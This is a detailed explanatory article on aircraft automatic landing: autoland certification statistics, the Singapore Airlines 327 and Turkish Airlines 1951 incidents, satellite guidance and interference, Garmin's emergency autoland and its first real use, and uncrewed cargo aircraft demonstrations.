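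The runway needs suitable lighting and an accurate ILS. Categories II and III also require a monitor some distance in front of the antennas to detect distortion in the signal. Metal surfaces reflect radio waves, so aircraft and vehicles can bend the guidance beams. In low visibility, controllers keep them out of sensitive areas near the antennas and leave longer gaps between aircraft, which reduces the number of flights a runway can handle. International guidance recommends that a departing aircraft pass over the localizer before the next arrival descends below 200 feet.

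Wind also limits automatic landing. A Boeing 747-400 may land automatically with a headwind of up to 25 knots, a tailwind of up to 10 knots or a crosswind of up to 25 knots. With one engine out, the crosswind limit falls to 5 knots. Autoland is therefore of little use in a gale, and pilots often land by hand in winds beyond its limits. Fog usually forms in light winds, so these limits seldom restrict the landings for which airlines most need autoland.

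### Proving a one-in-a-million limit

The FAA issued its current guidance on approving these systems, AC 20-191, on 20 May 2026. It covers landings with all equipment working, in ordinary conditions and in rare ones such as unusually strong winds. The probability of each of these outcomes must not exceed one in a million:

- The aircraft touches down less than 200 feet past the threshold, where the landing part of the runway begins.
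- It touches down more than 2,700 feet past the threshold.
- It touches down with the outer landing gear more than 70 feet from the centreline.

On a runway 150 feet wide, the last limit leaves 5 feet between the wheels and the edge. The FAA also limits the chance of landing hard enough to reach the structure's design load to one in a million, and the chance of banking steeply enough to scrape a wing or engine on the ground to one in 10 million.

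Suppose the outer wheels are 18 feet from the middle of the aircraft. The middle can then be up to 52 feet from the centreline. If the errors follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution centred on the runway, one landing in a million falls more than 4.89 standard deviations to one side or the other. The standard deviation must therefore be no more than

*52 ÷ 4.89 = 10.6 feet*

If the system aims for the middle of the permitted zone along the runway, it has 1,250 feet of room in each direction, which by a similar calculation allows a standard deviation of about 263 feet. The 5-foot altimeter error in the flare example moved the touchdown point by more than that.

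The FAA's *Automatic Landing Systems* (1968), which covered equipment for initial use in Category II, was looser. It required the aircraft's centreline to be within 27 feet of the runway's on about 95 per cent of landings, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 13.5 feet. If the wheels are the same and the errors follow a bell curve, about one landing in 8,500 would exceed today's 70-foot limit. But it also required manufacturers to show by computer analysis that the wheels would stay 5 feet inside the runway edge in the worst practical combination of winds.

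Real landing errors do not follow a bell curve far from the centre. A system might have a standard deviation of 8 feet on 999 landings out of 1,000, and of 20 feet on the other one, when the wind is unusually gusty. Its overall standard deviation would be almost exactly 8 feet, well below 10.6. But on the gusty landings the error would exceed 52 feet nearly 1 per cent of the time. Those landings alone would produce about nine such errors per million landings, nine times the limit. An engineer who fitted a bell curve to a few hundred ordinary landings would miss the problem.

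Flight tests alone cannot show that the chance of an excursion is as low as one in a million per landing. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million landings without an excursion, and manufacturers typically fly about 100 test approaches. They therefore simulate very large numbers of landings, varying the aircraft's weight and balance, the wind, the turbulence, the runway slope and the quality of the ILS beam according to how often each condition is expected. They then use test flights to check whether the simulation behaves like the aircraft. The FAA wants these flights to include at least four landings in steady winds of at least 80 per cent of the intended limit.

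The FAA requires an automatic landing to be at least as safe as an ordinary manual landing in which the pilot can see the runway. Manufacturers are not allowed to argue that crews use autoland so seldom that the overall risk is small.

### Singapore Airlines 327: a bent beam

A simulation covers only the conditions its designers include, and they assume that the airport protects the beam. On 3 November 2011, Singapore Airlines flight 327, a Boeing 777 arriving at Munich from Manchester with 162 people aboard, made an automatic landing without that protection.

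Morning fog had lifted, leaving 2 kilometres of visibility and a cloud base at 300 feet. Those were Category I conditions, so the controllers had gone back to normal spacing between aircraft. The airline's manual recommended autoland in such weather but warned pilots that the beam might be unprotected and that they should be ready to take over. The captain chose an automatic landing, and the crew did not tell the tower.

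The controller was working through a queue of delayed departures and cleared a small four-engined jet to take off ahead of the 777. The jet started partway along the runway and climbed slowly, so it was unusually low as it passed in front of the localizer antennas. It flew over them 13 seconds after the 777 touched down. All three of the 777's receivers picked up the same distorted signal, so comparing them revealed no fault. The disturbance was too brief for the ground monitors to register. The 777 also has a monitor designed to detect interference and hold the aircraft steady using its inertial sensors, but the autopilot still followed the distorted signal.

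The aircraft began to bank left in the flare. The captain called for a go-around and apparently pressed the go-around button at almost the same moment as the left main wheels touched the runway. By design, touchdown had switched off the automatic go-around mode, so the button had no effect. The autopilot was still engaged and steered left. The captain pushed the right rudder pedal, but this had no effect while the autopilot had control. About seven seconds after touchdown, the 777 left the runway at 123 knots.

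Both pilots were now pressing the right pedal, and their combined force disconnected the autopilot. The rudder suddenly responded, swinging the aircraft about 40 degrees to the right. It crossed the runway and stopped on the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft was almost undamaged.

The BFU (2018) listed the crew's decision to use autoland without the necessary protection among the immediate causes. It also criticised the airline's manual for recommending autoland without making pilots consider conditions on the ground. Germany's air traffic control company said the controller would have held the departing jet if the crew had announced their plan. The BFU wanted such announcements to become standard worldwide. They would take little effort, although a busy tower might sometimes have to refuse the extra spacing.

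### Guidance from satellites

Satellite-based landing avoids the problem of aircraft bending an ILS beam. In a ground-based augmentation system (GBAS), a ground station's receivers, placed at precisely surveyed points on the airport, compare the positions they calculate from satellite signals with their true positions. The station then broadcasts corrections and the path to the runway to approaching aircraft. Each aircraft uses this information to calculate its position relative to the path. One station can serve several runways.

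With satellite guidance, the autopilot can use much the same flare and rollout as with an ILS, but the errors are different. A disturbance in the upper atmosphere can delay the satellite signals and shift the calculated position without any sign the crew could notice. A corrupted broadcast could also send the aircraft along the wrong path. The FAA classes that failure as hazardous and requires the probability of an undetected change to the path to be extremely remote.

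AC 20-191 sets separate limits for undetected satellite or ground-receiver faults. With such a fault, the chance of landing too short, too long or too far to one side may rise to one in 100,000, and the far limit moves out to 3,000 feet. The manufacturer must assume that the fault has occurred, however unlikely it is, but may take account of the chance that the monitoring equipment will detect it.

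In 2018 the FAA authorised Category II approaches only with the instrument landing system (ILS). Its 2026 guidance sets out how manufacturers can get ground-based augmentation system (GBAS) equipment approved for Category II and Category III, although airlines need separate permission to use it. Only a few airports, including Frankfurt, have GBAS stations. Developers are also working on systems that find the runway with cameras.

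GBAS also depends on satellite signals that are very weak by the time they reach the aircraft. A jammer can drown them out, and a spoofer can imitate them to produce a false position. Both kinds of interference have been common since 2022 around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. Approaches to Tartu in Estonia relied on satellite navigation, so Finnair suspended flights there for about a month in spring 2024 after interference made two of its aircraft turn back. ILS does not use satellites, which is a strong reason for airports to keep it even where they install GBAS.

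### Turkish Airlines 1951 and the radio altimeter

Both ILS and GBAS landings rely on the radio altimeter for the flare. The crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 showed how dangerous a false reading can be, although the aircraft was not landing in fog. As the Boeing 737-800 descended towards the runway, its left radio altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet. The aircraft was actually at 1,950 feet, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*.

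The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and reduced the engines to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The right altimeter was working, but the autothrottle did not compare the two. Meanwhile, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide slope, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains. This kept the aircraft on its path but slowed it down.

The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the approach had helped hide the fault. Controllers had turned the aircraft in close to the runway without telling it to descend, so it had to meet the glide slope from above. Pilots expect low thrust while they lose the extra height. The approach was still unstable at 1,000 feet, so the airline's rules required a go-around, but the crew continued. They did not notice the falling speed or the rising nose until the stall warning shook the control column, and they then did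 not perform the recovery correctly. Four crew members and five passengers died, and 120 people were injured.

Boeing and many airlines already knew about faulty readings from these altimeters. Earlier crews had coped with the fault, so nobody treated it as a safety problem, as had happened with blocked airspeed probes before Air France 447. Crews did not report most cases, and the board thought more reports might have led Boeing to reconsider sooner. According to AVweb, this aircraft's altimeter had already malfunctioned twice.

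Mobile phone networks have since raised the possibility of false or missing radio altimeter readings on many aircraft at once. The altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. In January 2022, American phone companies began 5G service in a nearby band that extends up to 3.98 gigahertz. Strong transmissions close to a runway could affect all of an aircraft's altimeters together. The FAA temporarily barred autolands and other landings that depend on the altimeter at affected airports, unless it had cleared the aircraft's altimeter model.

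Airlines then fitted filters or more resistant altimeters to their fleets, and the phone companies agreed to limit their signals near airports until 2028. No airliner is known to have crashed because of 5G interference. In 2025, the US Congress ordered the sale of at least another 100 megahertz of spectrum between 3.98 and 4.2 gigahertz, which would bring powerful transmitters closer to the altimeters' frequencies.

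## Landing a small aircraft when the pilot cannot

Many turboprops and light jets fly with only one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the passengers usually don't know how to land. Emergency autoland is designed for this situation. When somebody presses a button or the pilot stops responding, the system picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. An airliner landing in fog, by contrast, has two pilots to choose the runway and supervise the autopilot.

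Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, developed the system now in service. The loss of a Learjet on 25 October 1999 directly inspired it, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The jet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with both pilots unresponsive before it crashed in South Dakota. All six people aboard died, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

Garmin began test flights in May 2014. Its engineers entered imaginary airports 5,000 feet above the ground into the navigation database so that the aircraft could practise the flare in mid-air, and they made the first complete landing in February 2016. The FAA certified the system in May 2020, on the Piper M600. More than 2,500 aircraft now have it, nearly 250 of them as a retrofit, according to Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. The main types are:

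| Kind of aircraft | Types |
|---|---|
| Single piston engine | Cirrus SR20 and SR22 (G7+ versions) |
| Single turboprop | Piper M600/SLS and M700 Fury, Daher TBM 940 and 960, Pilatus PC-12 PRO, Epic E1000 AX |
| Twin turboprop | Beechcraft King Air 200 and 300 series, as a retrofit |
| Jet | Cirrus Vision Jet, HondaJet Elite II, Embraer Phenom 300EV |

Garmin expects approval in 2027 for three Cessna Citation jets and the Beechcraft Denali turboprop. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports that a competitor, Skyryse, announced a system for aeroplanes and helicopters in March but gave no date.

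### How the machine takes over

A passenger can start the system by pressing a guarded button. The Cirrus jet has one on the ceiling, and the Epic has several around the cabin.

The system can also start without anyone pressing the button. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the autopilot levels it and waits for the pilot to respond. On the Piper, two minutes in this mode trigger a landing, according to Fliegerfaust. Some aircraft also prompt a pilot who has not touched anything for a long time, and the system takes over if the pilot does not respond.

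If the cabin loses pressure, the autopilot starts an emergency descent to thicker air without waiting for a command, because thin air can make a pilot confused and then unconscious. By default it turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, though manufacturers can change both settings. If nobody has switched off the descent mode by then, emergency autoland follows, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). The pilot has about two minutes to cancel an automatic activation before it takes effect. If someone presses the button to activate autoland, it takes effect within ten seconds. A pilot who recovers can take control at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

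The system then sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code 7700. A synthetic voice broadcasts a mayday on the last frequency the pilot used and on the international emergency frequency, 121.5 megahertz. Unless terrain is close, the aircraft flies straight and level for the next 25 seconds, or about 1.4 nautical miles at 200 knots, which gives controllers a moment to move other traffic. A second message gives its position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing. Near the airport, the system switches to the local frequency and repeats the message every 90 seconds.

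The cockpit screens show passengers the route and the next manoeuvre. Passengers can talk to controllers by following prompts on a touchscreen, which Garmin designed partly to keep frightened people's hands away from the controls and the disconnect button.

### Choosing an airport and landing there

The system chooses among airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the aircraft's remaining fuel if that is shorter. Each must have a published satellite-guided approach. The system ranks them by runway length, width and surface, crosswind, rain and storms, terrain on the way, and fuel. It favors airports with a control tower and generally avoids those that handle more than 15 million passengers a year. The aircraft's manufacturer sets the runway and weather criteria, so a jet and a small propeller aircraft in the same place may go to different airports.

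The system can therefore choose a runway that is not the nearest. It might rank a long runway 40 miles away with a control tower above a short strip ten miles away with a thunderstorm overhead. If the weather at the chosen airport then gets too bad, the system picks another. If it finds no suitable airport, it keeps flying and searching, and it may climb, by default to no more than 12,500 feet.

All this follows fixed rules, with no machine learning, so the same inputs always produce the same choice. Garmin's engineers looked for situations where the rules might fail, including one with the aircraft stuck at the bottom of an imaginary canyon 7,000 feet deep, according to The Air Current's *Emergency Autoland puts Garmin on the bleeding edge of autonomous flying*.

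The aircraft works out its position from satellite signals, so the approach needs no radio beams from the airport. It follows a path that the system builds from the published approach. If it reaches the start of the final descent too high, it circles there to lose height. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, and an automatic throttle controls the speed. A radio altimeter helps time the flare. After touchdown, the system uses satellite positions to stay on the centreline, brakes to a stop and, on most types, shuts down the engines.

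If the radio altimeter fails, the system uses satellite height for the flare. If that height were 10 feet too high, the flare would start late. The aircraft would then touch down at 4.8 feet per second instead of 3, under the previous section's illustrative flare rule for airliners. That landing would be firmer but survivable, which is enough for a last resort.

### What it cannot do

The system broadcasts its plan but cannot take instructions. If a controller asks it to turn or use another runway, it carries on as before, and it may land against the flow of traffic. It also cannot detect other aircraft. Airliners and many business aircraft have equipment that tells the crews of two converging aircraft which should climb and which should descend. Emergency autoland does not follow these commands, according to the Civil Aviation Authority and the FAA Safety Team's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.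 *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), states that it can follow them. The two regulators agree, and they are the safer guide.

The system also cannot detect a vehicle on the runway or go around to avoid one. The original version did not check whether a runway was closed. Newer software rejects airports listed as closed in digital notices, but not every aircraft has it. Controllers and airport staff therefore have to clear the runway and move everyone else out of the way. The aircraft blocks the runway after it stops.

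The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations supports emergency landing systems but worries that controllers may have very little time to respond. There is no international standard for how an aircraft under the control of such a system should behave or announce itself, and controllers in many places do not listen to the emergency frequency.

The system also needs a working aircraft with enough fuel and controls that move freely. It cannot overpower a pilot who has slumped over the control column, because regulations limit the force an autopilot may apply. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. At worst, prolonged jamming of the kind now common around the Baltic could keep the aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel.

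### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 registered N479BR took off from Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 p.m., according to Daleo's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that the twin turboprop dated from 1984 and had received emergency autoland in February. Two pilots were repositioning it for the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, with no passengers.

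The aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode engaged, followed by emergency autoland, which selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Buffalo River, the operator, says both engaged automatically, as designed. However, a conscious pilot has time to cancel emergency autoland before it takes effect. The operator's statement does not make clear whether the pilots were too busy to cancel it or had already decided to let it continue.

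The synthetic voice began to report "pilot incapacitation", a phrase from a fixed script that the pilots could not change. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that Ryan Barstad, the pilot of another aircraft, heard the broadcasts on the emergency frequency and then heard a man say they had lost cabin pressure. The man seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask. The Air Current adds that one of the King Air's pilots said they could talk only on that frequency. They would have had to cancel the landing to use another.

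When the aircraft was two miles south of the airport, the voice said it would touch down in 19 minutes. The King Air then flew a wide circle to the south-east, presumably to lose height. The tower controller treated it as an aircraft with no working radio. He told another pilot that a computer was estimating the arrival time and that the King Air would probably stop on the runway. He cleared the King Air to land on any runway, in case anyone aboard could hear him, and closed the airport to other traffic. The King Air landed safely at about 2:20. The next day, pilots flew it to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough not to need a pressurised cabin.

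The FAA and NTSB both opened investigations, according to the headline of AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither is known to have published findings. This was still the only recorded real-world activation in mid-October, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), so the system has yet to rescue anyone whose pilot was actually incapacitated.

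### Whether the pilots should have taken back control

As soon as the details came out, pilots argued about the crew's decision to leave the Garmin system engaged. Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, defended the decision. The crew were in cloud and icing over mountains, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. They also could not keep some of the system's help and take over the rest. They monitored the system and stayed ready to fly by hand if it malfunctioned.

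The first argument against them is that the King Air's flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. But US rules let a captain depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires, and a pressure failure at 23,000 feet is certainly an emergency. The FAA told The Air Current that a partly incapacitated pilot may use the system and that pilots may not use it "unless there is an emergency", which is a looser limit than the manual's.

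It is harder to judge whether leaving the system engaged was the safer choice. Two capable pilots gave up normal radio contact and landed with a system that could not go around if something blocked the runway. They may not have known about that limit, because the manual describes the system only in outline. Controllers also had to plan as if nobody on board could fly the aircraft. But a mild lack of oxygen can impair pilots' judgement without their noticing, so a crew that has just lost cabin pressure has some reason to distrust its own confidence.

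Townsley's reasons justify the descent over the mountains better than the landing. By the time the King Air was circling near Denver, it was much lower, and the tower was reporting a wind of only 6 knots. The pilots could have cancelled the system then, told the tower they were well and flown an ordinary approach. But taking over late in a flight is also risky, especially for a crew under stress, and the system was working. Without a published account from the pilots or the investigators, it is hard to call their choice reckless.

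Garmin had focused on passengers whose pilot could not fly, and less on what a conscious pilot might need. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, said the company was learning from the event. Letting the crew choose a radio frequency or correct the message about incapacitation would have removed much of the confusion.

### Why regulators accepted it

Garmin believed that meeting the full airline standard, with its redundant equipment and one-in-a-billion failure limit, would make its system too expensive for small aircraft. It argued that emergency autoland should meet a lower standard because, as project manager Bailey Scheel put it, "The catastrophic event's already happened."

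Some simple arithmetic shows why this is persuasive. Suppose that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft then always crashes. Suppose also that emergency autoland fails once in every 100 uses. These figures are illustrative, since Garmin and the FAA have not said which requirements they relaxed. The system cuts crashes from this cause to

*1 in 1,000,000 × 1 in 100 = 1 in 100 million flight hours*

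If pilots used the same system on every flight, one flight in 100 would end in a crash. Garmin told Aerospace America in 2020 that a system for routine landings would be much harder to certify.

The argument is weaker when the system activates by mistake, because a healthy pilot is aboard and no catastrophe has happened. IFATCA cites a Cirrus jet that was approaching Austin, Texas, in September 2024 when something hit it. Emergency autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot landed normally.

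Suppose that unnecessary activations happen once in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots cancel 99 per cent of them, the system adds about one crash in a billion hours, which is negligible beside the crashes it prevents. If they leave it engaged half the time, it adds one in 20 million hours. That is five times the rate of crashes that would still follow real incapacitation, but the system would still prevent about 20 crashes for each one it caused. The case for approval therefore holds even with a fair number of false activations, provided that cancelling is easy. The FAA paid particular attention to ease of cancelling after the two 737 MAX crashes. However, it also means that a confused passenger can cancel the landing by pressing the wrong button.

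Pilots' reliance on the system is harder to quantify. An owner who trusts the button might set off into weather that would once have grounded the aircraft, or fly despite a worrying symptom. The calculation above would then start from more emergencies. Cirrus's whole-aircraft parachute, introduced in 1998, is a useful comparison. It was controversial at first, and some pilots have used it when they could perhaps have landed. Cirrus nevertheless credits it with saving 270 lives since 2002, and pulling the handle has become normal. If using emergency autoland becomes normal too, more pilots who are still conscious will leave it engaged, and its reliability will matter more than regulators assumed when they approved it.

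Experience in service has so far provided almost no evidence about that reliability. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The main evidence is Garmin's flight tests and analysis of possible failures, most of which the public has not seen. The button is still clearly worth pressing for a passenger whose only pilot has collapsed. Two healthy pilots have the much better alternative of landing the aircraft themselves, so they need stronger evidence before they leave the landing to the machine.

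## Flying cargo and passengers with no pilot aboard

The FAA accepted emergency autoland partly because the catastrophe has already happened by the time a passenger presses the button. That argument does not apply to an aircraft that takes off without a pilot, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the machine will do all the flying. The machine must also do the parts of a pilot's job that emergency autoland leaves out, such as avoiding other traffic and obeying controllers.

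Most companies in this field still use a pilot, who works from the ground. The aircraft steers itself, and the pilot supervises it over a data link and changes the plan when necessary. Three American companies demonstrated cargo aircraft of this kind between August and October 2026. The Chinese company EHang has gone further with passengers, and China's regulator certified the company's pilotless two-seater in 2023.

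### Keeping clear of other aircraft

Pilots must look out for other aircraft whenever the weather allows, even while a controller is watching them on radar. An uncrewed aircraft uses detect and avoid equipment instead. Many aircraft are easy to detect because they broadcast their position or answer radar signals with a transponder. Some gliders, balloons and old light aircraft transmit nothing, so an uncrewed aircraft needs its own radar or cameras to find them.

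Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop common in regional freight. It divides the task of avoiding other aircraft into two functions. "Remain well clear" means manoeuvring early and gently to keep a comfortable distance, while collision avoidance means manoeuvring more sharply if the distance shrinks anyway. The company's system gives the remote pilot alerts and guidance for both, and the pilot is responsible for acting on them.

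The guidance comes from ACAS X, a method the FAA developed to improve on the collision warnings in today's airliners. Its designers considered a vast number of possible encounters and calculated in advance the expected penalty for every available manoeuvre in each one, counting needless alerts as well as collisions. They stored the results in a table. In flight, the computer estimates the other aircraft's position and motion, looks up the matching entries about once a second, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty.

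The American industry standard for large uncrewed aircraft considers an aircraft in cruise "well clear" of other traffic if it is at least 4,000 feet away horizontally or 450 feet away vertically. Near airports, the standard reduces the horizontal distance to 1,500 feet, because aircraft circling to land routinely fly within 4,000 feet of each other and would set off constant alerts. Reliable tested the change between these distances for the FAA with staged encounters at Hollister, a small Californian airport, and confirmed that the ACAS X guidance changed between the two kinds of airspace.

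Suppose that a Caravan flying at 160 knots meets a light aircraft head-on at the same height. The light aircraft has no transponder and is flying at 120 knots, so the two are closing at 280 knots. If the Caravan's radar detects it 3 nautical miles away, the time left is

*3 ÷ 280 × 3,600 = 38.6 seconds*

The remote pilot orders a right turn with 30 degrees of bank. The radius of the turn is *v² ÷ (g × tan(bank angle))*, where *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Here it is about 1,200 metres. The table below compares this encounter with a faster one, in which the other aircraft is a jet at 250 knots, the usual American speed limit below 10,000 feet. The radar range and reaction times are assumptions, not manufacturers' figures.

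| | Light aircraft, 120 knots | Jet, 250 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 280 knots | 410 knots |
| Time from detection to collision | 38.6 s | 26.3 s |
| Radar confirms that the target is real | 4 s | 4 s |
| Remote pilot decides and sends the command | 10 s | 10 s |
| Link delay and rolling into the turn | 2 s | 2 s |
| Time left for the turn | 22.6 s | 10.3 s |
| Closest distance, if the other aircraft flies straight on | about 4,200 feet | about 1,000 feet |

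The Caravan stays just outside the 4,000-foot limit in the first case and well inside it in the second. If the computer had turned the aircraft without waiting ten seconds for the remote pilot, the Caravan would have passed about 3,600 feet from the jet. This is a good reason to let the machine act alone when time is short, but a false radar target, perhaps a flock of birds, could then send the aircraft off its cleared path and towards real traffic. In practice a jet almost always has a transponder, which the Caravan could pick up from much further away, so radar range matters most for slow aircraft that transmit nothing.

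### Talking to controllers and losing the link

A remote pilot can hold an ordinary conversation with air traffic control. The data link carries the pilot's voice to the aircraft, whose radio transmits it on the local frequency, so nearby pilots hear it too. When a controller gives a new heading or height, the remote pilot reads it back and sends the new value to the aircraft.

Reliable's link uses two satellite networks, Iridium and Viasat, plus direct radio links from the ground near busy airports, according to *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026). Iridium's satellites are in low orbit, but Viasat's are about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a command sent through Viasat travels at least 71,600 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The aircraft's reply takes just as long. A half-second round trip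 hardly matters when the command is a new altitude, but it would make landing by hand very difficult. The aircraft therefore keeps the whole control loop on board, and the remote pilot changes only its instructions.

Having several links makes a complete loss less likely, but a power failure in the aircraft's communications equipment could still cut them all. Every uncrewed aircraft therefore needs a lost-link procedure, which typically runs as follows:

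1. The aircraft's computer expects a regular signal from the ground. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, the computer treats the link as lost.
2. It sets the transponder to 7400, the code that tells American controllers an uncrewed aircraft has lost its link.
3. It follows a route that the operator planned before the flight, often continuing as cleared for a while before it turns towards a holding point or an airport.
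4. The remote pilot telephones the controllers to confirm the plan, and they move other traffic out of the way.
5. If the link does not return, the aircraft lands by itself.

Controllers need the aircraft to be predictable, so following a known plan is usually better than improvising a cleverer one. But the plan can go out of date. A storm may have grown across the route since take-off. Or the link may fail after the remote pilot has accepted a new altitude but before the aircraft has received it, so the aircraft stays at an altitude the controller no longer expects.

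The operator also has to choose how long the computer waits after losing the link before it acts. A few seconds would cause needless diversions, while several minutes would leave the aircraft unsupervised for too long. Just before touchdown, continuing the landing is often safest. While the link is down, nobody on the ground can order a turn away from traffic, so the aircraft must be able to avoid a collision on its own, even if a remote pilot normally makes that decision.

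### Judging weather and diverting after a failure

A remote pilot can study radar images and forecasts for the whole route, and may know more about a storm 100 miles ahead than a pilot in the aircraft would. Nearby hazards are harder to judge remotely. A pilot aboard a Caravan can see ice building up on the wing struts, while a machine needs an ice detector or has to infer the ice from the extra power needed to hold the same speed. It also needs sensors for smoke and unusual vibration, which a pilot aboard would smell or feel.

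Rerouting an aircraft is fairly easy once a person or a system has recognised the hazard. In 2023 Reliable tested its response to simulated bad weather by sending new routes to an aircraft with a test pilot aboard, according to FreightWaves' *Reliable Robotics achieves milestone for uncrewed cargo flight*.

An engine failure leaves less time, and a Caravan has only one engine. If it is 10,000 feet above the ground and glides 12 feet forward for every foot it descends, it can travel 120,000 feet, or about 20 nautical miles, in still air. A headwind or a turn shortens that distance. The computer has to keep an up-to-date list of the runways within reach because it may not be able to get help.

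Sometimes no runway will be within reach. A pilot aboard would then look for a field without people or power lines, and teaching a machine to do this reliably is much harder than teaching it to find a runway. The best choice also depends on the load. If the aircraft carries only parcels, it makes sense to wreck it in an empty field rather than stretch a glide over a town, but if it carries passengers, the machine would have to weigh their lives against those of people on the ground.

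### Demonstrations, permissions and certificates

Companies often announce demonstration flights, operating permissions and type certificates in similar language, but the three mean very different things. A demonstration shows that an aircraft completed a task under particular conditions. An operating permission lets a named operator make certain flights within limits, which may include fixed routes, observers on the ground or a safety pilot aboard. A type certificate is a regulator's approval of the aircraft's design. To carry customers regularly, a company normally also needs an operator's certificate.

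The standard Caravan has a type certificate for flight with a pilot aboard. A company that adds equipment to replace the pilot changes the design and needs further approval. Neither Joby nor Reliable, the two companies flying automated Caravans, had that approval when they made their 2026 flights.

### Joby's crossing of the United States

Joby Aviation, best known for developing an electric air taxi, acquired its automated Caravan technology from Xwing in 2024. In September 2026, one of its Caravans flew from Concord, California, to the Outer Banks of North Carolina, arriving by the 16th, according to Browning (2026) in *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight*. Ryan (2026) reported in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* that the aircraft covered 3,199 miles and that the safety pilot aboard made no control inputs.

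The trip took four flights with stops at Phoenix, Fort Worth and Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. The aircraft taxied, took off and landed by itself at each airport, and it changed course around thunderstorms. Case reports in *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight* that, according to Joby, some of the airports were new to the aircraft.

A remote pilot on the ground was in command throughout. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) describes this pilot as supervising the flight, updating the flight plan and talking to controllers. Supervisors worked from California and Shaw, up to 2,300 miles away. The aircraft flew under an FAA experimental certificate for research and development, and the FAA required the safety pilot, according to Clubic's *Un avion autonome réalise le tout premier vol transcontinental presque sans pilote*.

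The crossing is good evidence that the system can handle ordinary flights between unfamiliar airports. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, as is Joby's total of 800 automated flight hours. Even if safety pilots had never needed to intervene in those hours, the record would show with 95 per cent confidence only that interventions are needed less than about once in 270 hours, which is how much an airline pilot flies in a few months.

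### Elroy Air and Reliable Robotics

In the last week of August, Elroy Air flew its Chaparral at Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana with nobody aboard. The Chaparral is a hybrid-electric aircraft that takes off vertically and can carry more than 500 pounds. It delivered medical supplies, spare parts, food and water. Popa (2026), in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana*, reports that controllers handled it alongside other traffic and that its route passed over houses.

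Elroy calls these flights autonomous, while the FAA (2026) calls the aircraft remotely piloted. Both can be true, because a machine can fly the aircraft while a person on the ground remains responsible for it. In its announcement, the FAA places the flights under its integration pilot programme but does not name the remote pilot or the certificate Elroy used. Elroy would not say how many flights it made, how far they went or whether the aircraft left its operator's sight, according to AIN's *Elroy Air Flies First Uncrewed Logistics Demonstrations under eIPP* (2026). Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the week's flights tested much more than Elroy's December 2025 delivery, when the Chaparral carried 213 pounds over 2.6 miles.

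Reliable Robotics flew its Caravan at Albuquerque International Sunport in October under the same programme, with a remote pilot supervising. The airport handles both airliners and military aircraft in controlled airspace (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*), so it is more demanding than a quiet airfield. According to AVweb, the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard or how long the flight lasted.

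On 21 November 2023, a Reliable Caravan with nobody aboard taxied, took off, flew a circuit at Hollister and landed in about 12 minutes. The remote pilot sat 50 miles away, and observers on the ground watched for other traffic, according to Aviation Week. The company now wants to carry freight from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. Flights on those routes would be a far better test of its detect and avoid system than a circuit with ground observers.

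### Large freighters, crop sprayers and air taxis

Merlin, another American company, is developing a system called Merlin Pilot for a much larger aircraft, the C-130J military transport, and plans a version for commercial freighters. Merlin Pilot would at first help a crew in the cockpit by monitoring systems and handling some communications. AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft* notes that it does not yet have civil certification and that any reduction in crew would need further review.

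Pyka serves a narrower market, and its aircraft already do paid work. Its Pelican Spray is an electric aeroplane that sprays crops with nobody aboard. In 2023 the FAA granted an exemption that allowed commercial use of the aircraft, which weighs up to 1,125 pounds. Crop spraying suits automation well because the aircraft flies low over a field that the operator can map and clear beforehand, usually far from other traffic. Automation also spares a pilot one of the more dangerous jobs in aviation. The exemption covers only crop spraying and would not let Pyka fly parcels into Albuquerque.

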